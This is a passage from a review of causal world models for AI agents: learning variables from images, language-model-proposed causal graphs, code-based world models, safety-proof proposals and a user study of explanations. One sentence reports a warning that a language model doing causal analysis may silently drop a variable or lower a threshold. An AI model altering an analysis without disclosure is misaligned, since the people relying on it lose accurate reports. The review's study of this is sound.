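Researchers can score a learned graph only against the true one, which they usually know because a programmer wrote the environment. They then give the algorithm the program's own variables. In the artificial environment of Yu and colleagues, no omitted variable affects two of the included ones. An algorithm could find 99.3 per cent of the dependencies there and still infer from a plant's log that opening a relief valve causes damage, if the log omits the alarm. Ghosh includes a hidden variable, the agents' intentions, but assumes that it affects the next state only through their actions. A programmer can guarantee this in a simulator, but in a hospital, a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient may reflect the same factors that determine how the patient fares.

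In a simulation, an agent can also play a million games at random, using only computing time. Ghosh advises against adding uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer. The links that a safety auditor cares about most, such as what happens when a valve stays shut during an alarm, tend to be those that nobody is willing to test. A recovery rate measured in a simulator is weak evidence about those links.

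Testing a learned graph against a known one also can't support the boldest claim for discovery, that an algorithm can find structure nobody had thought of, because somebody already thought of every link in the known graph. Where researchers had no complete graph, they mostly judged the learned links by whether they agreed with the rules of the game, and they treated surprising links, such as one from the clock to supply depots, as errors. They were probably right, but this procedure would also reject a true link that surprised everyone. To support the claim, researchers would have to take a learned link that experts had doubted or never considered and confirm it by intervention. Zhang and colleagues came closest. Their graph implied that more allied Heavy units would mean fewer enemy ones, so they simulated the change, and an allied Heavy unit destroyed an enemy one. This was a proper intervention,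 but MicroRTS players already knew that Heavy units can destroy each other.

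## Experiments that learn the variables from raw observations

In the simulated experiments above, people had already chosen and named the variables. A robot that sees its surroundings through a camera receives images instead, so an algorithm for causal representation learning has to find the variables in those images before anyone can ask which of them affect which.

### Why the variables are the harder half

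Causal links between the pixels of an image would explain very little. When a bright ball crosses a dark screen, the pixels behind it turn dark and the pixels in front of it turn bright, but no pixel has made another one change. The causes are quantities such as the ball's position and velocity. A function called the mixing function turns these causes into an image, and the learner has to reverse it without knowing either the function or the causes.

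Build-Marine has 42 possible arrows, and an algorithm can test each of them. But nobody can list every candidate variable, because any function of the pixels could be one. A wrong variable also does more damage than a single wrong arrow, because it changes the meaning of every arrow attached to it.

### Position, velocity and their mixtures

Take a cart on a straight track. At each step its position x grows by its velocity v, and its velocity grows by the agent's push a:

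x′ = x + v, v′ = v + a.

A single image doesn't show velocity, so suppose the learner receives two frames at a time. It could store x and v, but it could equally well store the mixtures m = x + v and n = x − v, which obey

m′ = 1.5m − 0.5n + a, n′ = 0.5m + 0.5n − a.

If the cart is at 10 with a velocity of 2 and the push is 1, the first pair of equations gives a position of 12 and a velocity of 3. The mixtures start at 12 and 8 and become 15 and 9. Half their sum is 12 and half their difference is 3, the same position and velocity. The two pairs of equations agree for every starting point and every push, so a longer recording would not help us choose between them.

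A preference for fewer arrows rules out the pair m and n. The original variables need four arrows, from x and v to x′ and from v and a to v′. The mixtures need six, because each new mixture depends on both old mixtures and on the push. But this preference does not always lead to the original variables. If the learner stores x and m, then x′ = m and m′ = 2m − x + a, which also needs four arrows. Since m is the cart's position one step later, this learner describes the motion by two successive positions and has no variable for velocity.

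Interventions can separate position from velocity. Suppose an experimenter with a simulator sometimes moves the cart without changing its velocity, sometimes changes its velocity without moving it, and records which change was made. Moving the cart changes both x and m, so that pair is ruled out if the learner is restricted to variables where each kind of intervention directly changes only one. The learner is left with one variable that depends only on position and another that depends only on velocity. If the experimenter always changed position and velocity together, the learner could not use the record to separate them.

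Even then, the learned variables are not fully determined. Position may be in centimetres or measured from the other end of the track, and velocity may be listed first.

### What the theorems guarantee and require

In identifiability theorems for variables, this remaining freedom counts as harmless. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition under which a method succeeds if each learned variable is an invertible function of exactly one true cause, in any order. A weaker guarantee covers only blocks of variables. For example, one block might contain everything about a ball and another everything about a paddle, with the ball's position and velocity still mixed inside its block.

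All such theorems need information beyond a pile of images. The main kinds are:

- **Interventions:** data from several environments, with an intervention on a different cause in each.
- **Known targets:** a record of which causes somebody intervened on at each step.
- **Changing conditions:** enough environments in which the causes have different distributions. One common theorem asks for 2n + 1 environments if n causes vary between them, so seven causes need 15.
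- **Sparsity:** a world in which each cause directly affects only a few others.

Most theorems also assume that two different states never produce the same image.

Good prediction cannot replace these conditions. Li and colleagues give the example of a video of a moving person, in which the position of one joint limits the position of another within the same frame. A network can predict the next frame well from a feature that combines the two joints, so training it to predict does not ensure that it separates them.

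### Looking for the fewest links

In Volodin's CauseOccam, one neural network turns each image into a short list of features, and another predicts the next features from the current ones. Training penalises every link that the second network uses, so the first network has to learn features that can be predicted with a sparse graph.

Volodin explains why the penalty applies to the links between features rather than to the features themselves. A designer could encode every state of a game mostly as zeros, yet each feature might still depend on many others. In CartPole, all four quantities are usually nonzero but still follow a simple law.

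A penalty on links can be trivially minimized by outputting the same features for every image. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness. To prevent it, a third network has to reconstruct either the whole image or the reward from the features. The choice matters to an auditor because features that only have to predict the reward can omit anything that doesn't affect the reward, so a graph built on them may have no variable for a harmful side effect.

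Volodin tested CauseOccam on small environments, including one called KeyChest, and reports that it can find the graph with the fewest links. That graph may not be the one people expect, as the cart example shows. Volodin expects the method to describe CartPole by the positions and velocities of the cart and the pole, but there too the cart's next position could replace its velocity without adding a link.

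### Using a record of interventions

*CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) uses known intervention targets. The system receives a sequence of images and, for each step, a list showing which causes were intervened on, but not their new values. It sorts its learned variables into one group per cause. To predict a group's next values, it can use the whole previous state but only that cause's entry in the list. Information that doesn't belong to any entry goes into a leftover group.

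Lippe and colleagues prove that two causes can be impossible to separate if people always intervene on both or neither. Their example is a ball that moves in two dimensions, where any two perpendicular axes may describe the motion equally well. When no entry in the list is a fixed function of another, their method recovers the part of each cause that the interventions affect. For example, if a ball can be in one of two boxes and an intervention moves it to the same place in the other box, the method can learn a variable for the box, while the ball's place inside the box goes into the leftover group.

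What counts as a variable therefore depends on what somebody can do to the environment. In the version of Pong that Lippe and colleagues built, nobody intervenes on the score, so the score belongs in the leftover group. An auditor who wanted to know what affects it would find no separate variable for it. (The researchers also add the ball's velocity to each image as an extra channel, since a single frame does not show it.)

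Their main test used computer-drawn scenes of an object under a spotlight, with seven causes: the object's position, rotation and shape, the spotlight's direction, and the colours of the object, the background and the spotlight. Each cause had a one in ten chance of an intervention at every step. The researchers measured how well each learned group predicted the true causes using R², the share of a quantity's variation that a prediction accounts for. A perfect method would score 1 for each group's own cause and 0 for the most closely related other cause. In scenes with seven different shapes, the better version of CITRIS scored 0.98 and 0.04. An adapted earlier method that also used the list of targets, but did not sort its variables by target, scored 0.80 and 0.29. When the researchers trained CITRIS on five shapes and tested it on two new ones, it scored 0.94 and 0.15.

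CITRIS assumes that causes affect one another only from one step to the next. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes an extension, iCITRIS, that also allows effects within a step but still needs the list of targets.

A robot that pushes a table often has no list of the objects its push will affect. BISCUIT, a later system by Lippe and others, works without such a list. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* that BISCUIT learns which variable corresponds to which yes-or-no interaction.

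### Variables without names

A list of targets also supplies names. The group that CITRIS assigns to the entry "spotlight colour" takes its name from that entry, which a person wrote. Without such a list, even a method that recovers the variables perfectly returns them as variable 1, variable 2 and so on. Kori and Russo say that the coordinates of a learned state need not have fixed names. A person has to add the names, and each one is a new claim that the identifiability theorem does not cover.

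*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives a typical example of how people name learned variables. The study used 10,000 images of a seesaw with balls, one of which could be hidden from view, and reduced each image to 256 light or dark pixels. The algorithm recovered the graph of the four underlying yes-or-no variables exactly. To interpret the variables, the researchers switched on one at a time and mapped the pixels that became more likely to be light. They had designed the scene, so they knew to look for a ball being present, the seesaw tipping and the hidden ball coming into view. Someone who examines a learned model of an unfamiliar machine has no such list of events to match against the maps.

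A learned variable's name can fit all the recorded data and still be wrong. Suppose an algorithm learns a variable from the screen of Build-Marine that measures how crowded the mineral field is. If every worker in the recorded data is mining, the variable rises and falls with the number of workers, and an analyst might call it "workers". But when five workers leave to build depots, the variable drops although the number of workers is the same. The analyst would then misread the arrow from "workers" to money as showing that more workers bring in more money, when the money depends on how many are mining.

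An analyst can test whether the variable's name is accurate by intervening in the game. If it is, adding workers away from the minerals should raise the variable, and sending workers away from the minerals should not change it. This variable would fail both checks. A high correlation in ordinary play is weaker evidence because many quantities in a game rise together, so Lippe and colleagues calculated their scores on separate images in which the causes varied independently.

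The rescalings that the theorems allow also affect how a person reads the model. One of them reverses a variable's sign, so a variable correctly named "speed" may fall as the cart speeds up. A push that speeds up the cart would then appear to have a negative effect. The analyst therefore has to establish the variable's direction and scale as well as its name. The designer of a hand-designed model does this work at the start, by choosing a named quantity and deciding how to measure it.

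### How well recovery works on harder images

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke and colleagues (2021) tested learned models in simple visual environments. In their physics environment, heavier blocks can push lighter ones. In their chemistry environment, changing one block's colour changes the colours of others according to a hidden causal graph. They found that a model can learn causal relations better if its design includes explicit structure and separate modules.

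*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test with about 200,000 realistic computer-drawn images, plus videos of falling objects, robots and traffic. The paper reports two scores. R² measures whether the learned variables together contain the information about the true causes. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each true cause with a single learned variable and averages the strength of the correlations. For the cart, if position and velocity are independent and vary equally, the mixtures m and n together determine both, so R² is 1. But each mixture has a correlation of only 0.71 with position or velocity, so the MCC is 0.71.

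The table gives the averages for three image scenes.

| What the method relies on | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers during training | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changes between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Recognising altered copies of the same image | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Several views of the same scene | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse links | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The first row shows that the images contain the causes and that the network can extract them when it is given their true values. Without those values, three methods kept most of the information about the causes but did not separate them. A learned variable that mixes three independent causes in equal parts has a correlation of 0.58 with each. The MCC somewhat understates how well a method separates the causes, because it also falls when a learned variable is a curved function of a single cause. Moreover, the methods in the third and fourth rows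 aim only to recover blocks.

Chen and colleagues did not design these scenes to meet the methods' conditions. The best method needs 2n + 1 environments, but the data had only four. Its MCC clearly improved on a new set of 40,040 images with enough environments. In another test, on images of people in rooms, the researchers gave the method wrong environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.77, far worse than always guessing the average.

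In 2026, Li and colleagues raised the scores by replacing the training task of reconstructing the image with contrastive learning, in which the network has to match items that belong together, such as two altered copies of an image. They kept the causal part of each method the same. The MCC rose from 0.48 to 0.62 on images of a ball on a slope, with seven causes, and from 0.25 to 0.36 on robot videos with 57 variables. The R² values were 0.94 and 0.92, so the learned variables again contained most of the information in mixed form. A person who tried to interpret a single learned variable would probably be reading several causes at once.

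### A test with real light

All the images in these tests were computer-generated. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead used a physical device, a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The experimenters control the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values of all five causes. A network trained on those values can recover all five from the images.

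The filters dim the light by an amount that depends on the difference between their angles, and a faint halo at the edge of the image reveals each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues reasoned that a method meant for many real problems should also work on this simple physical system. They tested three methods, each on data that met its assumptions about the causes, and repeated the tests with a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

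The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, uses a separate intervention on each cause. It was trained on 10,000 images from each of six environments. On simulated images its MCC was 0.89, and its graph had two wrong links. On real images the MCC was 0.29 and the graph had 7.6 wrong links on average, although five variables form only ten pairs. Five runs from different random starting points gave very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute this performance to noise, since the lamp flickers 2,000 times a second and the camera adds errors, while the method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image.

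A multiview method compares the camera image with sensor readings to extract the causes that both depend on. It recovered the three colours but not the filter angles, even though the sensor measured the angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processed the images had not captured the angles.

CITRIS failed on both real and simulated images, so noise cannot be the main reason. Its R² for the correct causes was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. The same version had scored 0.89 or more on the scenes with the spotlight. One difference is that Lippe and colleagues used the true causes to select the best model during training. Gamella and colleagues did not, because someone with a real problem would not know the true causes. They could not determine whether this difference explains the failure.

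These failures are fairly strong evidence of how the methods would perform for a practitioner. Gamella and colleagues first reproduced the original experiments on synthetic data, tried many settings, and got help from developers of two of the methods. But they could not rule out that a different network or more data would work. The test also covers only the step from causes to images, because the experimenters programmed how the five inputs depend on one another.

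### Where performance stands in 2026

Ding and colleagues avoid the naming problem by having people supply the names. Their encoder trains on images that come with the true value of every named variable, and the system then learns the links. (Networks with named concepts have a problem of their own, since other information can leak through them.)

Even a correctly named variable can be off in scale, so the system calibrates each one. It sets the variable to known values in the environment, compares them with its readings of the images, and fits an increasing curve that converts readings into true values. In a test with dominoes, the system recovered the true graph with 1,800 additional records of interventions, while the same number of additional passive images left six links without a direction. Across eight simulated tasks, it found the exact graph in two and made between four and nine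 errors in each of the others. On Balance, a task with five variables, it made six errors, while an older method that learns its own variables made four. Finding the links from images therefore remains difficult even when people supply the variables and their values.

Recent work without labels has made progress on a weaker goal, which is to recover variables up to an affine map (weighted sums and shifts). *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) includes an experiment with pairs of computer-drawn images in which some properties of the first image influence the second. The method recovered most of these properties up to an affine map. But m and n are weighted sums of position and velocity, so a method with this guarantee could still return m and n instead of position and velocity, and such mixtures make a causal graph hard to read.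 No method appears to have recovered the light tunnel's five inputs without labels since the 2025 test.

### From synthetic images to real ones

Success on synthetic images shows that an algorithm can recover causes when the conditions of its theorem hold. Gamella and colleagues note that developers test most new methods only on data they generated to fit the method's assumptions. In a real setting, somebody has to check the conditions, and the images alone do not show whether they hold. Even StarCraft violates several of these conditions. The screen shows only part of the map, so different states can look the same. Ordering a depot changes both the money and the number of depots, so the agent never intervenes on one without the other, and it cannot intervene on the clock at all.

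In a real setting, researchers also lack the true values they need to calculate R² or MCC. They can still measure how well the model predicts, but a model that uses m and n predicts as well as one that uses x and v. They therefore would not be able to tell a failed recovery from a successful one until somebody intervened.

The light tunnel is about as easy as a real setting gets, so failure there is informative, but Gamella and colleagues stress that success there would not guarantee success elsewhere. An auditor of a particular system would do better to test that system. The auditor could set a known quantity, such as the angle of a filter, and check that only one learned variable changes, apart from any others that the quantity affects. This can confirm variables that people already know about. A variable nobody had thought of has no known quantity to set, so researchers would first have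 to find a way to change it.

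## Causal models proposed or written by language models

A language model proposes variables that already have names, unlike methods that learn variables from images. Asked which quantities matter in Build-Marine, it will probably list workers, money, depots and barracks, draw arrows between them, and give a sensible reason for each arrow. No expert has vouched for the graph, although it reads like an expert's work. It comes from a large body of human-written text rather than from the agent's experience, and nobody can say which passages produced a particular arrow.

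Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, conclude that language models should not supply links, directions or constraints. A link from a language model may reflect the data, a common belief or the wording of the prompt, or it may be invented, and nobody can tell which once the graph is finished. Zheng and colleagues would let a language model summarise data, explain methods and run software, but the causal claims would come from formal algorithms and from assumptions that a person has approved. They also warn that a language model can change the graph without proposing any links, for example by dropping a variable without saying so or by lowering a threshold until a hidden cause appears.

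Experts, like language models, draw causal arrows from common belief, but an auditor can ask an expert where an arrow came from. A language model asked the same question will produce a fluent reason whether or not that reason had anything to do with the arrow. Requiring a person's approval helps only if the person checks the suggested arrow, and a plausible one is easy to approve without checking.

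### Averaging a language model's links with data

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, measured what language models add when they supply links and directions. They generated 10,000 rows of data from each of 26 published causal graphs, which had 8 to 70 variables and covered subjects from patient monitoring to football results.

For every pair of variables, their method stores four numbers that add up to 1, which measure the support for no link, for an arrow in each direction, and for a link of unknown direction. Three discovery algorithms, run on several samples, provide one set of these numbers, and three small commercial language models provide another. Each model receives the list of variables six times, three of them with descriptions, and returns the links it rates as likely, with its confidence in each link and its direction. The method averages the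 two sets with equal weight, keeps links whose total support reaches 0.3, and chooses the better-supported direction. It adds the strongest links first and skips any that would create a loop.

Suppose the algorithms give a support of 0.4 to a link from rainfall to runoff, 0.5 to the reverse link and 0.1 to no link. If the language models give 0.9, 0 and 0.1, the averages are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, so the arrow runs from rainfall to runoff.

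Kitson and Constantinou scored the graphs by F1, which is 1 for a perfect graph and falls with missing and false links. Graphs from the language models alone averaged 0.572, those from the data alone 0.662, and those from both combined 0.760. The combination beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 graphs. The graphs from the data contained 80 per cent of the true links, compared with 60 per cent for those from the language models. But the language models gave the correct direction for 96 per cent of the true links they found, compared with 77 per cent for the data. Their false links more often joined two variables that affect each other only through a third, or that share a cause, and were seldom true links reversed.

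This division of labour makes sense, because text about rainfall and runoff can supply the direction of an arrow that passive data often leave undetermined. But the data then do little to check these directions, which are the language models' main contribution. When Kitson and Constantinou compared graphs only up to Markov equivalence, the combination made 26.2 errors on average, against 26.6 for the data alone. The data also cannot rule out a link. If the language models give a link an average support of 0.7, it stays in the graph with 0.35 even if no algorithm ever found it. An auditor would therefore want to see the two sets of support values separately, because the average hides how much came from each source.

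### Whether the models recognised the graphs

All 26 graphs were public, so a language model might reproduce one from memory. Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent this by renaming the variables. In a well-known graph about lung disease, for example, "asia" became "endemic_travel". However, they had another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write the new names and descriptions, and gave it the true graph. Names such as "vaccine_induced_coagulopathy" may reveal an arrow by themselves.

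After reviewers raised the problem, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how recognisable each graph was, from 0 to 10. Renaming the variables helped with some obscure graphs but hardly helped with famous ones. When the prompt contained only names, renaming lowered the score of a graph about crop disease from 7 to 2. ALARM, a graph for monitoring patients, still scored 9, partly because it has exactly 37 variables. For well-known graphs, Claude could also match the new names to the old ones.

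Recognisability had almost no correlation with how much the combination improved on its better source (0.14 with names only and 0.18 with descriptions). This is weak evidence against recitation, because there are only 26 graphs and recitation could raise the language models' own score without widening that margin. The language models' separate scores are more informative, averaging 0.53 on the 11 graphs that the auditor rated 7 or higher from names alone and 0.60 on the other 15. On two graphs rated 9, about severe weather and protein signalling, they scored only about 0.4. The recognisable graphs also tend to be larger, which makes them harder, but models reciting whole graphs should still have scored much higher, though these models may have remembered parts.

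Even when language models are not reciting text, they depend on what people have already written. *Causal Cartographer* argues that language models have not demonstrated causal reasoning beyond memorising known relationships. If a designer changed Build-Marine so that barracks no longer required a depot, a language model that knew StarCraft might well still draw an arrow from depot to barracks. For a plant that nobody has described, it could offer only analogies with other plants.

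### Testing proposals by intervention

A language model's causal proposals are less worrying when they are tested. *CAMO*, a system by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests them in simulated societies where language models play the people. One set of language models reads about the subject and proposes variables and competing causal explanations for an outcome. Each new variable must be a formula over the logged quantities, such as a ratio or a moving average, and the system keeps it only if it reduces uncertainty about the outcome by a set amount. A discovery algorithm then looks for links between variables. If the direction of a link remains unclear, the system runs pairs of simulations that differ only in the value of the supposed cause, and confirms the link if the effect is consistent. If the results contradict the explanation, the system revises it.

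The formulas partly solve the naming problem because they show exactly how each variable is calculated. But the tests focus on the variables closest to the outcome. To explain how those variables arise, the system adds paths from the language models' original account. Some links in these paths may never have been tested experimentally, so an auditor needs to know which links the simulation confirmed. The method also requires a simulator that can repeat a run with one change.

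*Causal-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar loop for Crafter, an open-world survival game. The system corrects a causal model with feedback from the game, and a reinforcement learning agent uses the model to choose its actions. CausalCompose, by Song and Cai, also tests causal links by taking actions.

### A language model that consults a learned causal model

In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues, 2024), the language model proposes actions and queries a separately learned causal world model to predict their outcomes, rather than supplying the causal structure itself.

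The world model builds on BISCUIT, which learns variables from images and the agent's interactions. One network compresses the image, and another separates the result into variables. The system converts a sentence such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light" into numbers and predicts the next values of the variables. A final component, trained on a small set of labelled images, translates these values into named quantities. Fixed templates then turn the named quantities into a sentence for the language model.

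In a small grid world with cars and traffic lights, the causal model predicted the state correctly 95 per cent of the time after one action and 76 per cent after eight. Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, was correct 39 per cent of the time after one action and 0.5 per cent after eight, given a description of the environment and two examples. In a simulated kitchen, the causal model was correct 63 per cent of the time after four actions, and the language model 11 per cent. The causal model was worse at predicting what happens when the agent picks something up (43 against 69 per cent), which the researchers attribute partly to treating an object's three coordinates as independent.

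The comparison shows that a model trained on an environment can model it far more accurately than a general language model does. It cannot show how much the causal structure contributed, because the causal model was trained on a million images of the grid world and the language model was given only two examples. With 1.5 per cent of the images, the causal model's score for recovering the true variables fell from 0.99 to 0.60. An auditor would also have to check two steps that the fluent sentences hide: the labelling, which may attach a name to a mixture of learned variables, and the mechanisms, which a neural network still computes.

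### Writing the environment as a program

A language model can also write the whole causal model as code. In Build-Marine, for example, the rule for barracks would be a line of the program, and the variables that line reads would be the direct causes of the barracks variable. A reader can therefore derive the causal graph from the code.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) introduced an early system of this kind in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*. A language model writes a Python program that must explain the agent's experience so far, and revises it as the agent learns more. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find a way to some reward. This gives the agent something to try, but the program may then include rules that were never observed and are there only because they make a reward reachable. On grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience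 than deep reinforcement learning. The finished program runs without calling the language model again (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

One program for everything becomes hard to write as the environment grows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs, each about one regularity, such as that touching a skull kills the player. Each program gives probabilities pᵢ for the next value of a variable, and the system combines them with weights θᵢ:

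p(next value) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × pₘ^θₘ.

The system fits the weights to the recorded play, then deletes programs with low weights. Suppose one program gives a 0.9 probability that the player moves left and 0.1 that the player stands still, and another gives 0.2 and 0.8. If their weights are 1 and 0.5, the combined probability of moving left is 0.82. If both weights are 1, it is 0.69. Someone who reads the two programs without their weights cannot tell what the model predicts.

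Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari video games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions with extra or rearranged objects. The agent began with a recording of less than a minute for each original game. Pong is played to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores 100 for reaching a key. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no world model.

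| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much more from little experience than the others, and only its agent reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge, though it lost heavily at Pong. In a separate count, planning succeeded in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge. PoE-World's program correctly predicted the complete next state of that game in 31 per cent of randomly chosen frames, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder's. Removing a set of rules against physically impossible scenes reduced the number of successful plans from five to two but hardly changed the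 31 per cent, so predictive accuracy again did not reflect a difference that affected planning.

### Repairing the program when predictions fail

*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to environments described only in text. The program has to keep track of things that the latest text omits, such as what is in a closed drawer. The language model first sees a selection of recorded steps in which each type of action sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it has to write conditions for success. The system runs the program on other recordings, collects the wrong predictions, and returns up to 16 of them to the language model with a diagnosis. It accepts a repair only if the errors decrease over the whole set of recordings, which stops the language model from fixing one case while making the predictions worse overall.

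The researchers then used the program to look one step ahead. It predicted the text that would follow each of up to eight possible actions, and a language model chose one of those actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over seven environments and for two of them individually.

| Source of the predictions | Average | Household tasks | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4 | 17.5 | 83.3 |
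| Language model, consulted each time | 75.7 | 14.5 | 100.0 |
| WorldCoder's program | 64.4 | 3.5 | 66.7 |
| PoE-World's program | 69.3 | 3.5 | 83.3 |
| PatchWorld's program | 76.4 | 6.0 | 100.0 |

PatchWorld's program beat the older ones, which Bai and colleagues had to adapt to text, and it avoided using the about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task that the language model needed for predictions. Its lead over an agent with no world model is much less certain. That lead averages 2.0 points, but the mazes alone contribute 2.4, and the data set has only 26 mazes, a fifth of them for testing. On household tasks, the program made the agent considerably worse.

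A version with a table of remembered texts reproduced the wording better but completed fewer tasks (72.9 per cent). No program reproduced all the recordings that the system used to check repairs, in any environment or with any of the three language models. In the version with the table, an average of 28 per cent of the remaining errors came from the rules for how the environment changes, and most of the others came from reading or wording the text.

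### What reading the code can establish

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) argues that people can inspect, replay and verify such programs independently of the language model. This is an advantage over a neural network, because an auditor who doubts a rule can find the line, change it and run the program again. The code also defines its variables, so a misleading name is easier to catch than in a model learned from images.

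A clear rule can still be false. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fire bullets, which the game does not allow. Anyone who has played the game would notice the error, but someone reading a model of an unfamiliar machine would see only a well-written rule about a feature the machine might have. The program also let the player fly because it had no rule keeping the player on platforms and ladders, and no line of the code shows that omission. PoE-World's program represented these movements properly, but it had more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 in WorldCoder's, and was much harder to read. Writing the model as code therefore does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and readability.

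The record may also not be enough to determine which program is right. Bai and colleagues point out that many programs can reproduce the same recordings, from a list of remembered answers to a compact set of rules. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) warns that generated code can fit individual steps but have the wrong form of dynamics. Its system therefore probes the environment to choose the general form before fitting the numbers. Without such experiments, a language model that read the plant's log could write a short, clear rule for the relief valve that fits every entry but leaves out the alarm.

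People have written a great deal about Montezuma's Revenge, so a language model may base a rule on a recording, on text in its training data, or on both. The altered levels rearrange the objects but keep most of the rules, so testing on them does not show which source a rule came from. Developers could make audits easier by reporting how many recorded steps each rule applied to and whether anyone had tested it by intervention. A rule that no recorded step supports may still be right, but a reader should know that it came from the language model.

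These programs are neither wholly hand-designed nor wholly learned. People chose PoE-World's variables, since it relies on an object detector that the researchers had to correct by hand for each game. The language model wrote the links and mechanisms, and an algorithm fitted the weights. PatchWorld's language model also chose what to remember, but another language model picked the actions. Even a correct program would therefore explain only the predictions behind a choice.

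### World models for safety proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes an ambitious use for readable world models. It proposes that an AI system should come with a proof that it is safe, which requires three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they give. Black-box simulators rank low. Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if machine learning helped write them.

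The proposal lets AI write the model and relies on auditors to find any errors. This is attractive because checking a rule can be easier than thinking of it. The model is also separate from the system it constrains, so the auditors would not have to understand the agent's neural network.

The main objection is that the proof covers the world model and not the world. In the plant example, a verifier given the model from the log, without the alarm, could validly prove that never opening the valve keeps the probability of damage at zero, yet the plant would still suffer damage. Supporters can answer that a model need not be exact if it allows for error, for example by giving ranges of probabilities, and that operators can stop the system when events contradict the model. Both measures help with uncertainty that somebody has thought to include, but if the model omits the alarm, a range around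 the wrong probability may still exclude the right one.

Scale is also a problem. PoE-World needed thousands of lines of code for one old video game and still mispredicted most complete states. Experts would have to audit far more for a hospital or a power grid. The specification may be no easier to write, since a term such as "harm to a patient" has to be defined as a condition on the model's variables. These objections are weaker for narrow uses, such as a controller for one machine with known physics, than for a general assistant.

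The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding work towards the proposal in 2024, through a programme called Safeguarded AI. The code-writing systems of 2026 have some of the components it requires but do not yet meet its standard. PatchWorld's validator replays recordings, which can expose errors but cannot prove that none remain, and the system has no safety specification. Programs come closest to the standard where people control the rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes AutoWebWorld, which represents websites as state machines in which a program can check every transition. When the state machine also generates the website, the model is correct by construction. If the environment existed before the model, someone still has to check whether the model's rules match it.

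## Studies of people who use causal explanations of agents

Most studies have tested whether a causal explanation helps people predict an agent's next action, and whether they like the explanation and trust the agent. Few have measured whether people who read a causal model notice its errors.

### Predicting a StarCraft agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 30 to each of four conditions. One group only watched clips of the agent playing StarCraft II. A second also read explanations that named a relevant variable, such as one that the action was likely to increase. A third read explanations from the action influence model, whose graph the researchers had drawn by hand. The fourth read explanations from a more detailed version of that graph, which also included the agent's smallest actions.

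Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. Each answer was a sentence with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. In the test, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. Four clips required a causal chain from the training, and four required combining several chains. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one point and a wrong prediction none, for a maximum of 16.

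| Condition | Mean score out of 16 | Mean correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.23 |

The last column follows from a second scoring that gave no credit for "I don't know". The small difference between the two scorings implies that participants chose "I don't know" only six times in 960 answers, although those without explanations were wrong nearly half the time.

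Scores with causal explanations were 2.40 points higher than with no explanation (p = 0.006) and 1.97 points higher than with relevant variables (p = 0.034). (The paper's text swaps these two p-values, but its table is consistent.) No other pair of conditions differed significantly, so the study does not show that extra detail helped or hurt. Scores were slightly lower on the clips that required combining chains. Neither experience with StarCraft nor the number of questions a participant asked was related to the score.

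On five-point scales, participants rated the causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness (by 0.87), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). Ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly, although their predictions did. None of the four trust measures (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) showed a significant effect. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was mediocre, an explanation that left trust unchanged may have done no harm.

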